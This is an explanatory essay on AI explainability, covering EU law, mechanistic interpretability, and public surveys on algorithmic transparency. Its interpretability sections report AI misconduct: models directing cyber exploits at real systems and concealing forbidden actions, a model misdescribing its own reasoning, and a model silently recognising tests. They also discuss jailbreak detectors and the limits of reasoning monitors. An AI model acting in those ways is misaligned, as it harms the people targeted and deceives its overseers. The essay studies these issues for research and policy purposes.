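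*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes letting people query the model several times with their own questions, which makes it harder for a company to show them only convenient answers. The refused woman could ask what would have happened had she been a man. But she would have to think of that question, and she would have a limited number of queries. Barocas and colleagues add that enough answers would reveal the model, which companies want to keep secret. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, observe that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to the professionals who work with a system but not to the people it affects. Counterfactuals are therefore safest when the person who needs them, or an expert on her side, can choose the questions.

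### Is tested accuracy enough?

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. If hospitals choose a model they understand over one that finds more disease, some patients will go undiagnosed. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London as calling a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". Beyond medicine, Buijsman cites Krishnan's argument that even fairness does not require explanations, because statistics on outcomes are enough to reveal discrimination.

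Hatherley and colleagues answer that an accurate model does not guarantee healthier patients, because doctors have to interpret its output and may ignore it. They add that some researchers doubt the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Cynthia Rudin, for example, argues that simple models often match complex ones on structured data such as medical records.

Buijsman supports the first point with experiments. In one, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with the help of an 86% accurate system, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's was different.

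These results count against the claim that only a model's accuracy matters, but they give weaker support to explanations. They show that a hospital should measure patients' outcomes as well as the model's predictions. Buijsman acknowledges that common kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, have done little to improve how people rely on AI, a finding that a later section examines. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results overall, an argument from results cannot count against it. Hatherley and colleagues argue that developers should favour interpretable systems partly because doctors may refuse to use opaque ones. That is a practical reason to build interpretable systems, but it does little to establish what anyone owes patients.

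Lazar's answer is better because it addresses the conditions under which London's examples work. Researchers can test a drug in trials, and patients have good grounds to trust doctors, whose interests mostly match their own. Those conditions often fail elsewhere. If a judge jails a defendant before trial because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right, because the defendant was not released. Banks and borrowers also have partly opposed interests. Lazar also thinks legitimacy matters even when results are good, since even a wise and kind dictator lacks it. A reader who cares only about results will not accept the argument about legitimacy, but the points about testing and trust do not depend on it.

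Accuracy is also an average. A lender that is right about 95% of applicants is wrong about one in twenty, and those people need a way to find out and object. As Buijsman notes, a person can accept all the facts and still dispute the reasoning behind a decision, and she cannot learn that reasoning from an accuracy figure.

He proposes keeping the model's output apart from the decision that needs explaining. He describes a health insurer whose system pays claims automatically when they score high enough. Employees examine the rest without AI assistance, so whenever the company rejects a claim, a person can say why. This design is attractive, but some customers still wait longer and face closer scrutiny because of a score, and the employee cannot tell them why they scored low.

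### Do people explain themselves any better?

Zerilli and colleagues asked in a 2019 paper whether critics hold algorithms to a double standard. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent plausible reasons afterwards. If a loan officer may have invented her explanation in this way, it seems unfair to demand a better one from software.

Lazar replies that institutions can justify a decision without knowing what went on in anyone's mind. A loan officer can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she used, whether she treated similar applicants alike and whether she had the authority to decide. A bank that uses a model can show the same things. Buijsman adds that even an imperfect explanation gives other people something they can judge and disagree with. Even a loan officer who invents a reason commits herself to a standard, and an applicant can ask whether she applied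 it to others.

Where we do hold machines to a higher standard than people, that is as good a reason to ask more of people as to ask less of machines. Vredenburgh asks more of people. She opens with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom human officials arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Her right to explanation applies to any institution that leaves people in his position. The double-standard objection does succeed against anyone who wants a complete causal account of a model's decision, since nobody can give one for a loan officer's.

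### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions when a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

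Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only recital 71 does, and recitals are not binding, so Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. Others disagreed, and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* calls the question a matter of some legal controversy.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely settled whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be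 expected to understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, a kind of counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a human makes with the help of an AI system. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, the person affected can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article applies only where other EU law does not already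 provide this right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, and a delay to the rules that define such systems could leave it unclear whom Article 86 protects in the meantime.

The GDPR calls for an intelligible explanation of how the system used a person's data. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is less specific about personal data but also covers the rest of the decision. Neither law requires an explanation of the computations inside a model. Under Article 86, a candidate rejected after a HireVue interview could presumably ask how much the score counted and what else the employer considered.

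## The case for understanding what happens inside the model

A bank can disclose what its model is for and give each borrower reasons without knowing how the model works, and many AI researchers think this ignorance is dangerous. The best-known statement of their case is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei calls for much more research into what happens inside AI systems before they become far more powerful. He acknowledges that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, but readers can judge his argument without trusting him.

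### Systems that nobody specified

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, somebody wrote the code for tipping. The developers of a language model choose its general design, training data and training algorithm. Training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Amodei compares this to growing a plant on a trellis, and quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake.

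A statement of purpose therefore describes what the developer intended, and the model may do something else. Kroll's credit model, for example, learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. A large language model can do many more things than a credit model, so its makers may be unaware of much more.

Kroll answered that developers should test their systems properly. Amodei thinks tests are unreliable when a model has learned to deceive people, because its outward behaviour is then poor evidence. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by models in truly real-world conditions. But Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people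 and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Amodei also says that opacity legally blocks the use of AI in some fields, such as mortgage assessment, where decisions must be explainable. That is only partly right, since neither US credit law nor the GDPR requires lenders to disclose the model's computation. But the reasons a lender gives must be the real ones. If a bank had a language model read whole applications, including letters and account statements, the bank could test the effect of changing the income figure, but it could hardly test every phrase that might have mattered. Knowing which concepts the model used would help the bank check its reasons before sending them to the borrower, who would benefit without seeing the mechanistic explanation herself.

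The argument applies mainly to large models. A lender that uses a simple formula with a dozen inputs can read the rule directly.

### From activations to features

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers. The numbers at each stage are the model's activations. The 768 numbers that HireVue's language model produces for each answer are activations.

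Each layer contains many small units called neurons, and researchers began by trying to find out what each one responds to. In image models, some neurons responded to wheels or whole cars. Others made no sense, such as a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026). The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

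A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find these patterns. It takes a list of activations, *x*, and describes it as a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that description:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *x̂* is the rebuilt list, and training adjusts the numbers in *W* and *b* to make this loss as small as possible:

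$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. *λ* sets the weight of this second penalty.

Suppose a model had only two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4 on some word. Suppose the autoencoder had learned three patterns: A is the first neuron alone (1, 0), B is the second neuron alone (0, 1), and C is both together (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly from 3 of A plus 4 of B, or from 5 of C, so the first term is zero either way. If *λ* is 0.1, the second term is 0.7 for A and B but 0.5 for C, so training favours using C alone. In this way, the autoencoder can separate three features carried by only two neurons.

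Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or have another AI system do this. Anthropic's team found features for hedging or hesitating and for genres of music that express discontent. According to Amodei, the team found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers can turn a feature up or down to see whether it affects what the model does. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

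### Tracing an answer through the model

A catalogue of features shows which concepts a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

The researchers began by training a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of neurons. A cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, makes this substitution. For each prompt, the researchers added corrections, called error nodes, wherever the two models disagreed. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers copied the original model's attention, which moves information between tokens, without trying to explain it. They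 then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the next word. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as arrows. The researchers removed the weak points and arrows, then manually grouped features with related meanings.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

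The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This result is hard to explain unless the model was using Texas as a step towards the answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most people who add 36 and 59 on paper add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model instead makes two calculations side by side. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. In it, a feature that responds to any sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then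 combines the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It learned to add through training that adjusted its internal numbers whenever its predictions were wrong, whatever method it was using. Nothing in training requires the explanation to match the method.

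Both methods give 95, so checking the answer can't tell them apart. This hardly matters for small sums, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and a tester could check them all. But nobody can check every conversation a chatbot might have. A developer therefore needs to know whether a method that worked in testing will also work on untested questions, and knowing what the method is helps with that.

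The last-digit feature was also active where few testers would have looked for arithmetic, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year. The correct year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

### What chatbots tell people about themselves

A chatbot's explanation of its own answer may thus be the one a person would have given. Carrying the 1 does give 95, so the model's explanation of its sum is a good reason to believe the answer and is false only as a description of what the model did.

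When a model is used to make decisions about people, an accurate description of how it reached them matters too. Suppose an employor used a language model to rank job applicants and gave one of them the model's explanation, which was that she lacked experience. That might be true, but the model might have ranked her lower for another reason, such as a gap in her employment after she had a child.

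Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that this text often misrepresents the model's internal reasoning, and that relying on it in medicine may not be acceptable.

Some of what a chatbot reports about itself may be accurate, even though a model has given a false account of a sum. An October 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But users have no way to tell which parts of a chatbot's report are accurate.

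A loan officer who invents a reason for a decision can still be held to the standard it implies, but nobody is accountable for a chatbot's explanation unless the organisation that runs the chatbot adopts it. An employer that sends such explanations to applicants should check them first and take responsibility for them.

### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. For example, when the model gives the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to work by changing where attention goes, which the graph cannot show. The catalogue of features is also incomplete. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which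 case 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them.

How much an incomplete understanding of a model matters depends on the question. When Lindsey and colleagues studied whether the model plans its rhymes, they found that it can choose "rabbit" as the last word of a line before writing the line, and that suppressing the rabbit features makes it write a different line. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, but a single clear case is enough to show that the model can plan. To show that a model never deceives its users, they would need to understand nearly all of it. For the same reason, an auditor with today's tools cannot certify that a model has no faults, though she may be able to prove that it has one.

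### Clear explanations that may be wrong

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because of a statistical error in what was then the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The paper recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report how uncertain it is and test it against rival explanations.

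The California experiment is better evidence than a plausible label because it changed the model's answer in the way the graph predicted. But Méloux and colleagues say that even causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of random networks, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the indirect effects in a graph may not exist in the original model.

In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team put sparse autoencoders to a more practical test, using them to detect requests with harmful intent, including those that use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The team trained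 its detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but much worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to the task.

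The features helped the team notice a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, so a detector could have learned to recognise the formatting instead of the intent. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods exposed such flaws about as well, and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting concepts.

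Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though they didn't call the tool useless. They are not much more optimistic about transcoders, which attribution graphs depend on. Their experiment also showed that a detector can work well without explaining anything. A linear probe may be enough for a company that only wants to block harmful requests, but it gives no reason to a user whose innocent request it blocks.

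### Interpretability research in 2026

Both companies have since changed their approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on practical safety problems, and would measure its progress with experiments.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers catch much misbehaviour by reading what models write as they reason, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models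 at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites the recent incidents, which call for investigation and for explanations of their causes that the public can understand.

One newer tool translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt list is close to the original. This works like a sparse autoencoder, but with sentences in place of feature strengths. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was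 being tested but did not say so. Because training does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A layperson could easily mistake the sentences for a transcript of the model's thoughts.

The tool can also reveal facts about a user that a model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. This could matter to a borrower whose bank says its model never received her gender. An auditor could check whether the model had inferred it anyway. The auditor would then have to suppress that information and see whether the decision changed, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

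Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In 2025 Amodei said the company's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. With 2027 weeks away, Anthropic can pick up some useful warning signs but cannot reliably detect most problems.

Older tools also remain in use, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still call sparse autoencoders valuable. Cammarata thinks researchers may not need them. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. If he is right, researchers can study neurons without first training a second network to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis, and his employer, the startup Goodfire, has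 a commercial interest in it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

Studying single neurons has some practical support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in open models, although they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. The paper also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A developer that had used one of these methods could announce in good faith that it had removed knowledge of certain cyberattacks from its model, and a test of the model's answers might seem to confirm this. Researchers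 can hope to catch this kind of false disclosure by looking inside the model.

### Who can use the results

Few people affected by an AI system could use an attribution graph, and only a researcher with access to the model's weights can make one. Outsiders can study models whose weights are public, and the companies' researchers have released tools to help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, for example, published code and an online demonstration of a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. But findings about an open model may not hold for the closed one that an employer or bank uses. Interpreting the results also takes expertise. Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface for exploring graphs takes time to master and that their simplified diagrams lose information.

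Any benefit to the public therefore has to come through developers, auditors or regulators. In trials, several auditing teams found a fault that Anthropic had planted in a model, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei compares the eventual aim to a doctor who uses an MRI scan to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working, a process that benefits patients even if they cannot read the scans.

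People already rely on experts to check that medicines and aircraft are safe. Few people could assess a clinical trial or follow an engineering drawing, but they are safer because somebody competent has done so. Mechanistic explanations of AI can likewise be useful even if most people couldn't follow them. Surveys would have to establish whether people want experts to examine AI on their behalf.

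Medicine is an awkward precedent for this argument, however, because regulators approve drugs mainly on the basis of trials showing that they work, which favours testing over explanation. Aircraft are a better precedent, because engineers know what each part is for and investigators can often trace a crash to a particular part. Interpretability researchers would like to explain AI in the same way, but nobody designed it part by part, and they can explain only a little of it so far.

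Both precedents also depend on experts independent of the manufacturer. Drug regulators and air accident investigators can demand a company's records, and the authorities can withdraw a drug or ground an aircraft. But much of the research on closed AI models comes from the companies that built them. When Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic's own staff investigated and wrote the public account. They may have done so carefully and honestly, but in Bovens's terms this provides information without a forum. A forum would have to be outside the company and have its own access to the model.

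For now, even Amodei asks governments to require only disclosure. Companies would have to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He does not ask governments to make companies scan their models, because he thought in 2025 that the practice was too new to specify in law what companies should do.

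## What people ask to know in surveys and deliberations

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that in late 2024 only 18% of UK residents had heard of AI tools that assess people's eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of tools that predict whether someone will repay a loan. Most people will answer if a pollster asks what a welfare office should tell them about a tool they have never heard of, but few can have a settled view. In a deliberative study, researchers first teach a small group about the subject and let them discuss it. Their answers are better informed, but the group is too small to represent the public.

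### A month of discussion about three algorithms

BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes a deliberative study that the research company ran in April and May that year for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. The government wanted to know what public bodies should tell people about their algorithms, and it later introduced a standard for recording them. BritainThinks recruited and paid 36 people of different ages, ethnicities and social classes, with varying digital skills and levels of trust in institutions. Of these, 32 completed the study.

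Each participant began with one of three cases. In the recruitment case, a public body uses software that transcribes a recorded video interview and scores it against set criteria, much as HireVue's does. In the policing case, software uses past crime data to predict when and where a police force will need its officers. In the parking case, a camera reads number plates, and the system alerts a traffic warden to any car without a permit or an online payment.

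The study had three phases, each combining online tasks with a 90-minute video discussion in groups of six. In the first phase, participants gave their unprompted reactions to their case and said what they would expect to be told. In the second, they compared categories of information. In the third, they designed notices for the three cases with the researchers and commented on the results.

The participants started with very little knowledge of computer-assisted decisions. When the researchers asked for examples, some people named supermarket self-checkouts. Only a few remembered the algorithm the government had used in 2020 to award A-level results, the grades that decide university places.

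### The ranking of nine categories

In the second phase, 33 participants ranked nine categories of information by importance. Each category came with a question and a few examples of what it might include. A category earned nine points for each first-place ranking and one point for each last-place ranking, so one that everybody ranked in the middle would have scored five.

| Rank | Category | Examples that participants saw | Average score |
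|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Description ("how does an algorithm work?") | When the organisation uses it, how it works, what happens to the result | 7.21 |
| 2 | Purpose | Reasons for using it, why it is better than human decisions, alternatives considered | 7.18 |
| 3 | Risks | Possible problems and bias, and steps taken against them | 5.82 |
| 4 | Impact | Which groups it affects and how | 5.70 |
| 5 | Data | Data used, its sources, training data, sharing agreements | 5.12 |
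| 6 | Contact | Who is responsible, how to reach them, how to appeal | 4.42 |
| 7 | Human oversight | Who reviews decisions and who steps in when something goes wrong | 3.88 |
| 8 | Technical details | Failure rates, frequency of checks, time in use | 3.52 |
| 9 | Commercial information | Outside companies, cost, contract | 2.15 |

The top category was a description of the algorithm, which participants wanted to be clear and not too technical. Two of its three examples concerned when an organisation uses the algorithm and what it does with the result. The category's ranking therefore does not mean that people would rather understand an algorithm's workings than know its purpose, although the questions alone might suggest that.

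Description's lead over purpose is also tiny. With 33 people, the averages correspond to totals of 238 and 237 points, so purpose would have ranked first if one person who put description just above it had swapped the two. BritainThinks warns that the sample is too small for statistically significant findings. The ranking does support the conclusion that this group wanted a plain description and a statement of purpose well ahead of everything else.

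The technical details category, which ranked eighth, covered failure rates, checks and how long the algorithm had been in use. An auditor would call these evidence of performance. No category covered how a model computes its output, so the study cannot show whether people want mechanistic explanations. The low score for technical details therefore does not count against interpretability research.

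The labels also confused participants. The researchers meant "data" to cover whatever an algorithm uses or learns from, but many people thought first of their own personal data and wanted to know who held it and for how long. Participants prioritized personal data over other data, so the category's fifth-place ranking probably combines answers to two different questions.

Some people did not want to hear about risks. One man ranked them last because he thought mentioning them would frighten readers and create doubt. Others thought this information was especially important when the stakes were high. Most eventually agreed that it should be available to anyone who looked for it.

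### Two tiers of information

Participants wanted all the information to be public but also simple. When they had to design notices, they resolved this conflict by dividing the information into two tiers. The people affected receive the first tier before or when they encounter the algorithm, without having to ask. It contains a description of the algorithm, its purpose, and a way to find out more or raise a query. The second tier contains all the information, on a website or through an automated phone line, for anyone who wants it.

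Contact details had ranked sixth but ended up in the first tier. Once people imagined receiving a parking fine or a rejection, they wanted to know whom to call. A ranking in the abstract can miss this because a phone number is useful only when something has gone wrong.

How much participants wanted to know also depended on what they stood to lose. They rated their trust in the parking system 7.5 out of 10 on average, and most were satisfied with a sign at the entrance that linked to more information. Average trust in the policing system was 4.7. Participants suggested leaflets and radio announcements for it, though some worried that criminals could exploit any details about the data. Average trust in the recruitment system was 3.9, and participants wanted the most information about it.

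In the recruitment case, the candidate learned about the algorithm only from the email that gave the result. Participants thought she should have known before deciding whether to apply. They also wanted the criteria disclosed so that candidates could prepare and later understand why they had or had not succeeded. These match two of the uses Vredenburgh gives for explanations, planning ahead and checking a decision afterwards. Participants also expected each candidate to get a personal message about how the algorithm had assessed her application, which comes close to a decision explanation.

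The group also saw two existing examples. Participants liked Helsinki's online register, which offers short summaries with a link to more detail. They found New York's downloadable document long and full of jargon, and most assumed it was meant for academics or experts.

### Simple or detailed, for citizens or for experts

BritainThinks also made participants choose a single priority. The percentages look more precise than they are, so the table gives the number of people as well.

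| Most important | People (of 32) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple information for citizens about decisions that affect them | 12 | 38% |
| Detailed technical information for citizens about decisions that affect them | 10 | 31% |
| Simple information for citizens about algorithms in general use | 5 | 16% |
| Detailed information for experts, journalists and charities | 3 | 9% |
| Detailed technical information for citizens about algorithms in general use | 2 | 6% |

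Most people in the group put decisions about themselves first, but they were much more divided on how much detail they wanted. Seventeen chose simple information, and 15 chose one of the three options that involve detailed information. Nearly a third of the group put detailed technical information about their own cases first, so it would be wrong to conclude that laypeople want only a short notice.

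It is less clear what those ten people hoped to get. The only technical details they had seen in the study were things like failure rates. Some may have wanted the exact criteria and weights behind a decision, and others may have just thought more information is better. To find out, an interviewer would have had to ask what they would do with the information.

Only three people put experts first, but opinions shifted in the last phase, when participants worked with realistic examples. Some admitted that they would be unlikely to read such material, and they came to think that experts' access mattered more than their own. They expected journalists, researchers and charities to go through the details and raise any concerns. One participant feared that without independent scrutiny "an untrained eye will just assume it's right".

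### What people ask when nobody gives them a list

BritainThinks gave its participants categories drawn from discussions with officials and from other countries' transparency standards. People who choose from a list can't ask for something that isn't on it. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people ask a researcher their own questions instead.

Researchers interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered an algorithm that a company had built for Austria's public employment service to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The service shelved it in 2021 after objections about privacy, before it went into live use. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors how older people move, sleep and eat. Each participant could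 question the researcher for 30 minutes, and then had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Halfway through the questioning, the researcher handed over a list of questions that AI practitioners had compiled.

Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups:

| Group | Typical subject | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | Inputs, outputs, errors, overall logic | 187 |
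| Usage | Operation, effects on relationships, correction of mistakes | 89 |
| Context | Intention, deployment, responsibility | 69 |
| Data | Type, source, quality and safety of the data | 43 |

Nearly half of the 388 questions concerned the system's specifications, but many of these, and most of those about data, came only after people had received the practitioners' list of technical questions. The list probably prompted some of them, so the total may overstate people's interest in technical information.

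The specifications group is also broad. It includes 34 questions about what the system can do, 51 about its errors, limits and reliability, 31 about which facts about a person it considers, and 14 about the meaning of technical terms. The other 57, about its output, how it learns, its overall logic and the type of algorithm, are the closest to questions about a mechanism. People took most of these word for word from the list.

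People did ask unprompted about the facts a system considers, almost always in the employment case. One counsellor asked what the input "regional labor market" meant. The researcher explained that it described how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor replied, "I find that quite discriminatory", and later voted against the system. The counsellor only needed to know what the input was to object to it, as with clothing in Kroll's credit model.

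Participants asked 158 questions about context or usage, topics that the practitioners' list did not cover. They wanted to know why the employment service was introducing the algorithm, whether a counsellor could still have a proper conversation with a job-seeker, and what would happen if the system made a mistake. One care worker asked whether people could shower with the wristband on. Schmude and colleagues found that people who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how to operate it. The votes fit this pattern, as eleven of twelve people accepted the wristband, while five voted for the employment algorithm, six voted against it and one declined to vote.

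The task probably influenced the questions participants asked. Someone who must vote on whether an employment service should use an algorithm has good reason to ask about its purpose, while a job-seeker it has already placed in a low category would be more likely to ask why. Most participants in both studies were imagining a decision, so the results may understate how much people want reasons after an unfavorable one.

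### What the polls ask

Polls reach far more people, but each question usually covers only one kind of transparency. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how important it was that a doctor or other healthcare provider tell them if they are using AI in their care. Of these, 44% answered "extremely important" and 27% "very important" (72% combined, before rounding). In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Kikuchi (2026) summarises the responses as showing that people are unsure whether providers use AI and want to be told if they do.

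This wish is widespread. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans across demographic groups say it is highly important*, the share who hold this view ranges only from 62% of English-speaking Asian adults to 76% of people aged 65 and over. Pew also asked half the sample about particular uses of AI. EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI* reports that about 81% wanted to know when it was used in diagnosis or in analysing scans, but only 56% when it was used in scheduling appointments. Like the participants in the BritainThinks study, people cared more when more was at stake.

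Pew asked whether providers should tell patients that they use AI. EMARKETER describes the patients who said yes as wanting providers to explain how they use it. Those patients may also want an explanation, but Pew did not ask about that, so EMARKETER is treating evidence for use disclosure as evidence for explanation.

Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* presents an earlier survey of 2,022 American adults, from May 2024. The survey asked people to imagine that an algorithm had determined whether they got a job interview. 83% said they would want to know specifically what information about them the algorithm had used, and 91% would want the chance to correct any mistakes in that information.

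These answers support telling applicants about the data used in their own cases. This would tell them more than a general notice but less than a full explanation of the decision, because a list of facts doesn't show which ones led to a rejection. The higher figure for corrections makes sense, since people mostly want the information so they can act on it.

The largest figures come from readers of news. Trusting News' *Journalists should disclose their use of AI. Here's how* describes a project in which ten news organisations collected more than 6,000 responses from their audiences in July and August 2024. Of those who responded, 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, 87.2% said it would be important to know why journalists had used it, and 94.2% thought it important to understand how journalists would remain accurate and ethical when they used it. The Local Media Association's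 *2025 News Consumer Insights* (2025) reports that in a follow-up survey that year, 97.8% would want to know if a newsroom had used AI.

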